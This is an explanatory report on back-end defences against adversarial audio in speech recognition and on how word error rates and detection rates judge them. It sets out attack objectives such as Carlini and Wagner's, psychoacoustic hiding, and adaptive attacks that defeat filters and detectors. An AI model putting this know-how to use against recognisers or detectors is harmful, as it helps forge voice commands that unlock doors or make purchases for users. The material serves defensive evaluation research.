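# Back-end defences against adversarial audio in speech recognition, and the error rates used to judge them

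## The speech recognition pipeline and where its back end begins

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken language into text. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri use it, as do dictation, conference transcription and some telephone surveillance systems. Often no person reads the text, because the recogniser passes it straight to a program that unlocks a door, sends a message or makes a purchase. Adversarial audio exploits this lack of human review. It is sound that someone has altered to make the recogniser produce different text, usually so slightly that people still hear the original words.

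Researchers have proposed defences for most parts of a recogniser. Back-end defences act late, on the scores the recogniser computes internally, on the search that turns those scores into words, or on the finished transcript. Some only flag suspicious recordings, while others try to stop the attack from working. Their effectiveness depends on what information the earlier stages preserve.

### From waveform to transcript

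Suppose somebody says "lock the door" to a smart speaker. The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage many thousands of times a second. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser on which researchers have tried many attacks, works with 16,000 measurements a second, so a two-second command arrives as a sequence of 32,000 whole numbers, called the waveform.

Most of the waveform doesn't help distinguish words, so the next steps reduce it. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes the usual sequence. Software selects the stretches that contain speech, filters out high frequencies and cuts the rest into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a frame contains. A filter then regroups the frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates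 people's uneven perception of pitch. A logarithm compresses the intensities, much as hearing does, and a cosine transform condenses the result into a short list of numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

These numbers are the acoustic features. Engineers designed the procedure by hand, and none of it is learned in training. It discards information, so several different waveforms can yield the same or nearly the same features, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They add that neural networks work well without the cosine transform, which is why newer systems often leave it out.

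The acoustic model comes next. It is a neural network that takes in the features and, for each frame, gives a score to every symbol it can output. Carlini and Wagner explain in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) that DeepSpeech has 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a special "blank". It produces 50 sets of scores for each second of audio. The softmax function converts these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one within each frame.

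At this point the two-second command is a grid of 100 columns with 28 probabilities in each, but "lock the door" has only 13 characters, counting the spaces. DeepSpeech handles this difference in length with a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If the blank is written as a dash, "ll-oockk" becomes "lock". The blank is needed to keep double letters from being merged into one, so "doo-or" becomes "door", while "dooor" becomes "dor".

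Many strings collapse to the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all of them:

$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \; \prod_{i} y^{i}_{\pi_i}$$

Here $p$ is the phrase, $\Pi(p)$ is the set of frame-by-frame strings of the right length that collapse to $p$, and $y^{i}_{\pi_i}$ is the probability the acoustic model gives symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$.

The decoder has to find the phrase that maximises this sum, but there are far too many phrases to try them all. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and collapses the resulting string, which is fast but crude. Beam search keeps a limited number of promising partial transcripts, extends them frame by frame and drops the weakest. Abdullah and colleagues illustrate the need for beam search with a recording of the word "lock". A model might produce "llo-ockk" or "ll-ok-kk" for this recording. The collapsing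 rule turns these into "loock" and "lokk", neither of which is a word.

A language model supplies the missing knowledge of which words exist and which tend to follow one another. In the classical account, which Aalto University's *Speech Recognition*, an online textbook chapter, sets out, the recogniser looks for the word sequence $H$ that best explains the observed features $O$:

$$\hat H = \operatorname*{argmax}_H \; P(O \mid H)\, P(H)$$

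The acoustic model supplies the first factor and the language model the second. The language model can decide between words that sound alike, but if its weight is too great, the decoder replaces what the speaker said with a more common phrase. If the decoder is correct, it outputs the transcript "lock the door", and another program acts on it.

Older recognisers kept these models separate and trained each for its own objective, so combining the best individual models did not necessarily produce the best system. End-to-end systems replace several of them with a single network that maps audio features to text. How much of the pipeline this replaces depends on the design. A network trained with CTC treats its output symbols as independent of each other, given the audio, so it cannot learn which words follow which. Aalto University therefore classes it as only an acoustic model. Attention-based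 networks predict each piece of text from both the audio and the text they have already produced, so the same network also does the work of the language model.

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, is attention-based. One half of the network encodes spectral features, and the other half writes the transcript one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The acoustic model and the language model are no longer separate parts that a defender could inspect or replace. The system still produces logits, but one set for each token instead of each frame, and it still searches over possible continuations. Engineers call the writing half of such a network its decoder, but in what follows "decoder" means whatever turns scores into a sequence of words. Some end-to-end systems still use a separate language model. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026)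 tested four kinds of recogniser, including an attention-based network that used a separately trained language model during decoding.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a recording with a small, deliberately computed change that makes the recogniser mistranscribe it. Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, describe a clip that sounds like "hello world" to a person but is transcribed as "open the door".

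That attack is targeted, since the attacker chose the target phrase in advance. An untargeted attack only aims to make the transcript wrong. Chen and colleagues mention audio that stops a user from waking a voice-controlled device, for which any wrong transcript will do. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, because an attacker gains little when "sentence" comes out as "sentense". Their argument is fair for a single misspelling but doesn't cover all untargeted attacks.

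Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole recogniser, including its trained parameters, and can compute how each sample of the waveform influences the output. A black-box attacker sees only the transcripts, or builds the adversarial example on a different recogniser and hopes that it transfers. Researchers disagree about how often such examples transfer. Abdullah and colleagues found that examples made by gradient-based optimisation almost never transferred, even between two copies of a recogniser that shared architecture, training data and initial random seed. Chen and colleagues replied with examples that transferred from DeepSpeech to commercial services such as Microsoft's Bing recogniser. They attributed the earlier failures to weak traces of the target phrase in the audio, not to anything inherent in speech recognition. Transfer matters to any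 defence that checks one recogniser against another, because the check fails if the attack fools both.

An attacker may feed the sound to the recogniser as a file, which preserves every sample exactly, or play it over the air from a loudspeaker. Playback adds echoes, background noise and the effects of the microphone, so the attacker must design the adversarial change to survive them. Park and colleagues regard over-the-air examples as more robust for that reason. Commands sent by laser or ultrasound exploit the microphone's hardware instead. The recogniser may well transcribe such a command correctly, in which case its scores and transcript show little that is unusual.

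Much of the research on defences measures itself against the attack of Carlini and Wagner. Pizarro and colleagues write its objective in this form:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_t\big) + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The original recording is $x$, the change added to it is $\delta$, the recogniser is $f$ and the target phrase is $y_t$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the recogniser's output is from the target phrase. For DeepSpeech it is the negative logarithm of the phrase probability defined above, so it shrinks as the target becomes more likely. The term $\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$ is the total energy of the change, and including it keeps the change quiet overall. The limit $\epsilon$ caps the change at any single sample, which rules out a brief loud click. The constant $c$ sets how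 much extra noise the attacker will accept for a better chance of producing the target phrase.

Carlini and Wagner tried the attack on 100 recordings with ten wrong target phrases each, in the white-box setting and with the audio fed in as files. Every attempt produced an exact match to the target phrase. On average, the peak of the added noise was 31 decibels below that of the speech, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it. The perfect score applies to a recogniser from 2018 or before, but the attack's objective is still in use.

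In the same experiments, a refined version of the loss reduced the average noise to 38 decibels below the speech, but the quieter examples were reliable only against greedy decoding. When beam search decoded the same audio, the transcript often moved towards the target phrase without reaching it, so an example fitted to one decoding method can fail under another. A defender might also find other weaknesses, because the loss formula has no term that rewards logits resembling those of natural speech, or a target phrase that survives small disturbances. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can add such a term.

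The formula also ignores differences in audibility between noises of equal energy. Psychoacoustic attacks exploit masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) introduced the idea, using the kind of hearing model found in MP3 compression to keep the added noise, as far as possible, below the level a listener would notice.

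### Where the back end begins

In this report, the back end is everything after feature extraction: the acoustic model, the decoder, the language model and the transcript. The front end captures the sound, cleans it and converts it into features. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, divides the two at the same point for distributed speech recognition, in which a phone extracts the features and sends them over a data channel to a remote "back-end" recogniser.

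This is a working definition, because papers draw the line differently. *Deep Learning for Environmentally Robust Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Geiger and colleagues, 2017) covers ordinary noise, not attacks. It uses "front-end" for enhancing the speech or its features and "back-end" for adapting the acoustic model, and it discusses transcripts only a little. Chen and colleagues sort defences by where the defender installs them: ahead of the microphone, between microphone and recogniser, or inside the recogniser. They place the cross-checking of several recognisers in the second group, although it compares finished transcripts. They use "back-end operations" to mean the actions that a transcript triggers, such as opening a garage door.

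Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a more recent scheme in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks and defences for robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. They divide defences that operate while a system is running into input moderation and output moderation. Input moderation looks for anomalous inputs, or cleans and restores them before the model runs. Output moderation checks the model's predictions, either by analysing how the output behaves or by comparing predictions across transformed versions of the input. For speech, they class compression, smoothing and similar treatment of the audio as input moderation, and a method that compares the transcript of a segment with that of the whole recording as output moderation.

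For most defences, this split matches the one between front end and back end, but the two can differ for defences that act in the middle of the recogniser. Pizarro and colleagues randomly choose the numerical precision of the network's arithmetic for each recording. This leaves the input alone and checks no output, so it fits neither kind of moderation well, but it clearly belongs to the back end. Defences that work on the features are also borderline. Li and colleagues classify a detector by Samizade and colleagues, which runs a neural network on MFCCs, as input moderation. The detector uses nothing that the acoustic model or any later stage produces, so it belongs to the front end.

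The method of Kwon and colleagues, as Park and colleagues describe it, is harder to classify. The defender passes the recording through a randomly chosen filter, which removes low frequencies, high frequencies or a narrow band, and then has the recogniser transcribe both the original and the filtered version. The two transcripts stay similar for benign audio but diverge for an adversarial example. The filter works on the waveform, at the very front of the pipeline, but the defender can detect an attack only by comparing the transcripts.

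It therefore makes sense to classify a detector by where its evidence arises, and any other defence by the part of the recogniser it alters. By this rule, Kwon's method is a back-end detector with a front-end component, as is *WaveGuard* (2021), which similarly applies a range of audio transformations. If the defender skipped the comparison and returned only the transcript of the filtered audio, the same filter would count as a front-end defence. Li and colleagues reach the same classification for a different reason, since their definition of output moderation includes comparing predictions across transformations. Chen and colleagues would disagree, because they classify such defences by the filter's position.

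A back-end detector of this kind has the same weaknesses as its filter. Park and colleagues note that in many over-the-air attacks, the attacker already accounts for filtering when computing the change to the audio, and then the two transcripts may agree on the wrong words.

### Flagging an attack and recovering the words

A defence can aim to flag the attack or to recover what the speaker said. For example, a person might say "lock the door" while an attacker's added noise makes the recogniser write "open the door". A working detector flags the recording and the door stays closed, but the spoken command is lost, so the door is not locked. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) points out that detection does not remove the perturbation. A defence that recovers the words returns "lock the door" and the speaker gets what they asked for, though the attack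 may go unnoticed.

The defence may also break the attack without restoring the speech, so that the transcript reads, say, "log the drawer". This counts as a success if the test is whether the attacker got the target phrase, but as a failure if the test is whether the transcript matches what the user said.

The same mechanism can be used to weaken attacks and to detect them. Pizarro and colleagues randomly change precision to make attacks less effective, and separately compare the transcripts produced at different precisions to flag attacks. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other, because a transcript may change enough to reveal the attack and still be far from the spoken words.

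Detectors also harm legitimate users differently from defences that alter the audio or the model. Each time a detector raises a false alarm on benign audio, it rejects or delays a legitimate request. A defence that alters the audio or the model may instead make the transcription of ordinary speech slightly worse all the time. Pizarro and colleagues name this as a common fault of input transformations and of adversarial training, in which developers train the recogniser on adversarial examples. Which problem is easier to tolerate depends on the use. A voice assistant can ask its owner to repeat a command, so flagging may be enough. A live captioning system can't ask a broadcast speaker to repeat a sentence, so flagged audio leaves a gap in the text.

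## Word error rate and the three texts it can be measured against

A transcript such as "log the drawer" can count for or against a defence, depending on the text it is compared with. Researchers usually make the comparison with the word error rate (WER), the standard measure of how well a recogniser transcribes ordinary speech. Those who test attacks and defences use the same formula with different texts, so a low WER is a good result in some tables and a bad one in others.

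### Counting the errors

WER compares a hypothesis, which is the text the recogniser produced, with a reference, which is the text that serves as the standard:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of reference words missing from the hypothesis (deletions), $I$ the number of extra words in the hypothesis (insertions), and $N$ the number of words in the reference. If a user says "please call my sister tonight" and the recogniser writes "please call my mister tonight", one word in five is wrong, so the WER is 20%.

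Before it can count errors, the scoring program has to decide which words correspond. Going position by position doesn't work, because a recogniser that drops the first word would then get every later word wrong as well. The program therefore looks for the alignment with the fewest errors. This minimum is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance. Von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, compute it with the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, which builds the answer up from shorter pieces of the two texts. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ words of the reference and the first $j$ words of the hypothesis, then

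$$d(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} d(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(deletion)} \\ d(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insertion)} \\ d(i-1,\,j-1) + c & \text{(match or substitution)} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. The starting values are $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$, since turning a text into nothing takes one deletion per word and building one from nothing takes one insertion per word. For the reference "open the front door now" and the hypothesis "uh the bore", the algorithm fills in this grid:

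| | (start) | uh | the | bore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| open | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| front | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| door | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| now | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom right cell gives the total of four errors, which over five words is a word error rate of 80%. The two texts share only "the". "Uh" replaces "open", "bore" replaces one of the last three words, and the other two are missing.

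Several alignments may reach the same minimum number of errors but divide them differently among substitutions, deletions and insertions. For example, if the reference is "front door" and the hypothesis is "door now", the program can count two substitutions, or it can match "door" and count one deletion and one insertion. A claim that an attack works "mostly by substitutions" therefore depends partly on how the software chooses between tied alignments.

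The total occasionally depends on the scoring software too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes a widely used scoring program called sclite, which aligns the texts using a penalty of 3 for an insertion or deletion and 4 for a substitution, then counts the errors. Suppose the reference is "please call my sister tonight" and the hypothesis is "sister tonight at half past". With equal penalties, the best alignment has five substitutions, for a WER of 100%. With sclite's penalties, five substitutions total 20, while matching "sister tonight" leaves three deletions and three insertions, which total 18. sclite therefore uses the second alignment and counts six errors, for a WER of 120%. Such cases are unusual, but they are most likely when the two texts have little in common, as they do after a successful attack.

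The reference may also contain mistakes, because a person had to transcribe the speech. NIST's *ASR Metrics* describes one collection in which the human-written closed captions had a WER of 10.3%. Sclite can allow for ambiguity by accepting either "what are" or "what're", and by treating a mumbled "the" as optional. The attacker's target phrase is known exactly, because the experimenter chose it.

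### Why the rate can exceed 100%

A recogniser can miss or replace each reference word only once, so substitutions and deletions together can't exceed $N$. Insertions have no such limit. If a user says "stop" and the recogniser writes "please stop the music now", it gets the one spoken word right but inserts four others, so the WER is 400%.

An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, because every reference word counts as a deletion. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (Moore and Li, 2026) reports this case for a model that produced no text on two test sets. A recogniser that returns nothing therefore gets a better score than one that writes a long wrong sentence, although both lose the speaker's words.

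Rates above 100% are common under attack, and *TransferBreaker* (2026) attributes them to different causes in different kinds of recogniser. Whisper predicts each new piece of text partly from what it has already written, so an attack that corrupts its representation of the audio can make it repeat itself or write fluent text unrelated to the recording. Its WER reached 164.2% on Arabic. A CTC network can't run on in this way because the number of audio frames limits the length of its output, but it can still break one word into several malformed pieces, and the extra pieces count as insertions. MMS-1B, a multilingual CTC model, reached 171.0% on Portuguese.

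Very different outputs can have the same WER. In one example from *TransferBreaker*, the speaker says in Portuguese that the train arrived ten minutes late, and Whisper writes a subtitling credit followed by thanks for watching. The sentence has ten words and the output seven, none of them shared, so the WER is 100%, the same as for an empty transcript. Yet a reader would see fluent, correctly spelled text with no sign of an error.

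*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports word error rates as high as 485.7%, or nearly five errors for each spoken word. Some researchers prefer a measure with a ceiling, such as the match error rate, which uses the same alignment but can't exceed 100%. It also gives the same result whichever text is the reference. Von Neumann and colleagues object that the ceiling also limits how many errors the measure can register.

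### Characters and whole sentences

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters:

$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{S_c + D_c + I_c}{N_c}$$

If a recogniser transcribes "Please call my sister tonight" as "Please call my mister tonight", one of the five words is wrong, so the WER is 20%. Only one of the 29 characters, counting spaces, is wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is 3.4%. A near miss like this raises CER less than WER. CER also suits writing systems that don't separate words.

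Tibetan, for example, marks syllable boundaries but does not consistently mark word boundaries, so measuring WER requires a program that first divides the text into words, and the score depends on that program. Moore and Li found that the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. On one set of recordings, Wav2Vec2, a CTC model, had a lower CER than a small version of Whisper (47.2% against 49.1%) but a higher syllable error rate (86.9% against 76.2%).

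Attack research often uses CER to set a threshold. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) looks for one noise that disrupts any recording. It counts an attack as successful only if the CER between the transcripts before and after the attack is above 50%, to exclude trivial misspellings.

The sentence error rate (SER) ignores how many errors an utterance contains and asks only whether there are any:

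$$\mathrm{SER} = \frac{\text{utterances whose transcript differs from the reference}}{\text{all utterances}}$$

Sentence error rate (SER) is much stricter than word error rate (WER). Pizarro and colleagues tested a CTC model on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook recordings. Its WER was 2.04%, but its SER was 25.50%, so about a quarter of the sentences contained at least one mistake. Moore and Li also use the abbreviation SER, but for syllable error rate.

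When the reference is the attacker's target phrase and success requires an exact match, the attack's success rate is 100% minus the SER. SER and WER can rank recognisers' robustness differently. Pizarro and colleagues computed Carlini and Wagner's attack on models running at 32-bit precision, then transcribed the same audio at a lower precision. For one CTC model, the WER to the target was 25.72% and the SER 83%. For one Whisper model, they were 79.48% and 72%. Whisper looks far more robust by WER, but 28 of 100 attacks on it produced the whole target phrase, compared with 17 on the CTC model. Presumably the attacks that failed on the CTC model missed by a word or so, while those that failed on Whisper produced quite different text.

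### Pooled and averaged rates

A test set contains many utterances, and there are two ways to combine them. If utterance $i$ has $e_i$ errors and $N_i$ reference words, and there are $n$ utterances, then

$$\mathrm{WER}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i N_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{WER}_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{N_i}$$

The pooled rate weights every word equally, while the averaged rate weights every utterance equally. Suppose a test has two recordings: a 20-word sentence transcribed with one error, and the command "stop", transcribed as "shop". Pooling gives two errors in 21 words, or 9.5%. Averaging the two rates, 5% and 100%, gives 52.5%.

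Both conventions are in use. Von Neumann and colleagues define the standard WER as the pooled one, while *Political corpus creation through automatic speech recognition on EU debates* (2023) computes a WER for every sentence and averages the results. NIST lists both plain WER and the mean WER per news story. Moore and Li give both formulas, but had to take one column of error rates from an earlier report with no indication of which formula was used.

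There is a good case for averaging per-utterance error rates when measuring attacks, because an attack succeeds or fails on a whole recording, regardless of its length. But averaging magnifies the effect of insertions in short commands. If 100 utterances contain 1,000 words in total, and the recogniser adds 20 extra words to the one-word utterance "stop", the pooled rate rises by 2 percentage points and the averaged rate by 20. One bad transcript could then look like a general loss of accuracy or, if the reference is the target phrase, a general success for the defence.

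Attack experiments often use only about 100 recordings because computing each adversarial example is slow, so the uncertainty in the error rate matters. Moore and Li estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw utterances at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, compute the error rate on it, and repeat this 10,000 times. The spread of these rates indicates how much the error rate depends on which utterances were in the test set. If the test set contains only a few speakers, the spread can't show how well the recogniser would do with others.

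### One formula, three references

Suppose now that the user's recording contains an attack. The truth, meaning what the user said, is "please call my sister tonight". The attacker's target phrase is "open the front door now". An experimenter knows both and can compare any transcript with each of them:

| Transcript | WER to the truth | WER to the target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the front door | 100% | 20% | The attack got all but one word of its phrase |
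| please call my mister tonight | 20% | 100% | The attack failed and most of the command survived |
| uh the bore | 100% | 80% | The attack failed, but the command is lost |

In the first row, the transcript shares no word with the truth, so four substitutions and one deletion give a WER of 100%. It differs from the target only in lacking "now". In the second row, the figures are reversed. Either measure would be enough to tell these two rows apart, since one is high when the other is low, but the third row shows why both are needed. Its WER to the truth is the same as in the first row and its WER to the target is nearly as high as in the second, yet the transcript would neither open a door for the attacker nor call the user's sister.

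The defender wants a low WER against the true transcript, which measures whether the defence recovered the speech, and a high WER against the attacker's target phrase, which measures whether the defence kept that phrase out of the transcription. An untargeted attack has no target phrase, so of these two measures only the WER against the true transcript applies.

The third possible reference is a second transcript of the same audio, such as one from another recogniser or from the same recogniser run at a different precision, as in the detector of Pizarro and colleagues. A high WER between the two transcripts may indicate an attack. This is the only one of the three rates that a system can compute while in use, because it requires neither the true transcript nor the attacker's target. However, a low WER doesn't prove that the audio is safe, since an attack that produces the same words in both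 transcripts gives a rate of zero.

When neither of two transcripts is the correct one, the choice of reference is arbitrary, but it can change the error rate. "Open the front door" and "uh the bore" differ by three errors. The rate is 75% if the first is the reference, because it has four words, and 100% if the second is, because it has three. A detector needs a fixed rule for choosing the reference, or it could give the same pair of transcripts two different scores.

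Some experiments use the recogniser's transcript of the original, unattacked recording as a substitute for the true transcript. This text is easy to confuse with the third reference, but it comes from different audio, which a defender in the field doesn't have. Using it excludes the recogniser's ordinary mistakes, so the comparison isolates the effect of the attack. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* uses it for its 50% threshold.

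*GhostPrefix* (2026) studies attacks that play a short sound before the user speaks. In one version, the recogniser is supposed to write the attacker's phrase and then transcribe the user's words as usual. To check the second part, the experimenters remove the phrase from the transcript and compute the WER between the rest and the transcript of the original recording. Contrary to the usual reading, a low WER here is good for the attacker, because it means the attack changed little else in the transcript.

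The more familiar measures work poorly on such a transcript. If the recogniser writes "open the door please call my sister tonight", the WER against the truth is 60%, all from three insertions. The share of spoken words it got right, which sclite also prints, is 100%.

### Reading the direction of a result

Papers often put WERs measured against different references in the same table. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, measure untargeted attacks by the WER against the true transcript and targeted attacks by the WER against the attacker's target phrase, with arrows in the column headings to show which direction favours the attacker. For the largest Wav2Vec2 model they compare, the WER is 2.85% on benign audio, 11.08% under an untargeted attack, and 0 under Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. Because the last figure is measured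 against the target phrase, the zero means that the model transcribed the attacker's phrase without error every time.

The meaning of "accuracy" can change in the same way. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracy as the share of recordings that the recogniser transcribes correctly. A transcript counts as correct if it matches the original text for benign audio, or the target text for adversarial examples. An accuracy of 100% on adversarial examples is therefore the worst possible result for the defender.

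Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) report in the results section of *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* that their best defence against one attack decreased the WER to the truth by 22.3 percentage points, and the rates in their table support this. Although they define their terms carefully, their abstract mistakenly calls the change an increase, which would make the defence harmful.

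The length of the target phrase also affects the WER to the target, because it is the denominator. Qin and colleagues chose target phrases about as long as the original sentences, reasoning that nobody could realistically turn a ten-word clip into twenty words. Olivier and Raj also matched lengths. With equal lengths, an attack that fails completely scores about 100%. An earlier paper by Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021), instead used targets of one to five random digits. If the target is one digit and the recogniser writes five other words, the WER to the target is 500%. The defence is no better than one that scores 100% on a five-word target, but the 500% raises an average much more.

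### Żelasko and colleagues: two kinds of attack, two references

Żelasko and colleagues provide an early example of why both references are necessary. They used three white-box attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings to test two recognisers, DeepSpeech 2 (a CTC model) and a more recent attention-based model built with the Espresso toolkit. The fast gradient sign method changes the waveform in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, seven in these experiments. The third, which they call the imperceptible attack, is psychoacoustic and runs for longer.

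All three attacks had a target phrase, but only the imperceptible attack produced it. With the other two, the WER to the target stayed close to 100%, while the WER to the truth rose steeply. At the middle of five noise levels, projected gradient descent raised DeepSpeech 2's WER to the truth from 10.9% on benign audio to 97.5%. The researchers therefore treated these two as denial-of-service attacks, which only stop the recogniser from working, and reported just the WER to the truth for them. They reported both rates for the imperceptible attack.

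They suspected that projected gradient descent would come closer to the target with more steps. Joshi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later tried 500 steps on another recogniser. At the same noise level, the WER to the target fell to 40.71%, and with ten times as much noise it fell to 16.47%. With seven steps, it had never been below 90%. So the same algorithm may amount to an untargeted or a targeted attack depending on how many steps it runs, and an experimenter who measures only the WER to the truth won't notice the change.

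The results for DeepSpeech 2 under the imperceptible attack show how far the two rates can diverge once there is a defence. One front-end defence adds random noise to the recording. The other uses a vocoder, a neural network that rebuilds the waveform from a compressed version of it, in the hope of removing the attack.

| Defence | WER on benign audio | WER to the truth under attack | WER to the target under attack |
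|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| Random noise | 20.9% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| Vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Vocoder, recogniser trained with noise | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, attacker knows the vocoder | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |

Without a defence, the recogniser wrote the target phrase almost perfectly. Random noise mostly prevented this, raising the WER to the target from 5.1% to 80.1%. But it hardly changed the WER to the truth, so the users' words were still lost, and it nearly doubled the WER on benign audio. Random noise would therefore seem a strong defence if measured only against the target, but useless if measured only against the truth. The vocoder did better on both counts, although the recogniser still made about one error for every two spoken words (a WER of 48%).

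In the last row, the attacker computed the noise against the vocoder and the recogniser together. The target phrase still did not appear, and the researchers describe the attack as partially defended. That is accurate if the danger is a forged command, but for a user who needs the recogniser to work, a WER of 97.6% is hardly better than no defence.

Whether attacks appear to transfer also depends on which reference is used. When Żelasko and colleagues played each recogniser the adversarial examples they had made for the other, neither produced the target phrase, and the WERs to the target were 99.5% and 102.3%. But the examples made for Espresso raised DeepSpeech 2's WER to the truth from 10.9% to 81.2%, while those made for DeepSpeech 2 raised Espresso's only from 4.4% to 17.9%. The researchers attributed part of the increase for DeepSpeech 2 to the loudness of the noise needed to attack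 Espresso.

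## What a detection percentage tells

Word error rate measures errors in a transcript, but a detector only flags a recording or lets it through. It can miss an attack or flag ordinary speech by mistake, and a claim such as "95% detection" covers only the first kind of error.

### Four outcomes

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, tried several detectors on 100 benign recordings and 100 adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. One of the detectors, temporal dependency, compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the matching part of the transcript of the whole. On an English recogniser with a language model, it gave these results:

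| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 70 (true alerts) | 30 (missed attacks) |
| Benign recordings | 7 (false alarms) | 93 (correctly passed) |

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flagged adversarial examples / all adversarial examples | 70/100 = 70% |
| False alarm rate | flagged benign recordings / all benign recordings | 7/100 = 7% |
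| Precision | true alerts / all alerts | 70/77 = 90.9% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions / all decisions | 163/200 = 81.5% |

Many papers call the detection rate "recall" or the "true positive rate", and call the false alarm rate the "false positive rate". The share of attacks missed, here 30%, is the "false negative rate".

Precision and accuracy depend on how many benign recordings the test contains for each attack, unlike the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which each use only one row of the first table. With 1,000 benign recordings and the same 7% false alarm rate, this detector would raise 70 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 90.9% to 50%, while its accuracy would rise from 81.5% to 90.9%.

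Accuracy also merges the two kinds of error. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) mentions a rival detector for which only accuracy had been published, so the effect of its false alarms was unknown. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, preferred the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ the detection rate. They chose it because they considered usability and security equally important. The right balance between the two probably differs between a bank and a music player.

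### Moving the threshold

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each recording and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the score is the WER between two transcripts, in percent. Five benign recordings score 0, 5, 10, 25 and 40, and five adversarial examples score 20, 35, 60, 80 and 100. The choice of threshold then determines both error rates:

| Flag scores above | Attacks caught | False alarms |
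|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 15 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores as more suspicious than a random benign recording. Here the adversarial example has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. (A tie would count as half.) A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5 (*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, 2019). The AUROC falls below 0.5 when attacks tend to look less suspicious than benign speech. The detector in the first table had an AUROC of 0.91, which can't be computed from the four counts there because they reflect only one threshold.

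### Choosing the threshold

A defender can set the threshold from benign audio alone. In one version of their method, Pizarro and colleagues fit a bell curve to the scores of benign recordings and flag any new recording whose score is too improbable under that curve. This controls the false alarm rate without assuming anything about the attack, but it doesn't show how many attacks the detector will catch.

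The bell curve may also fit badly. In their later work on numerical precision, Pizarro and colleagues report benign scores with a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 1.75 for one recogniser. These scores are averages of word error rates, so they can't be negative, yet a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put almost half of them below zero. Most of the scores must be zero or close to it, with a few much larger. Counting the benign recordings that exceed a proposed threshold is safer than estimating the false alarm rate from the curve.

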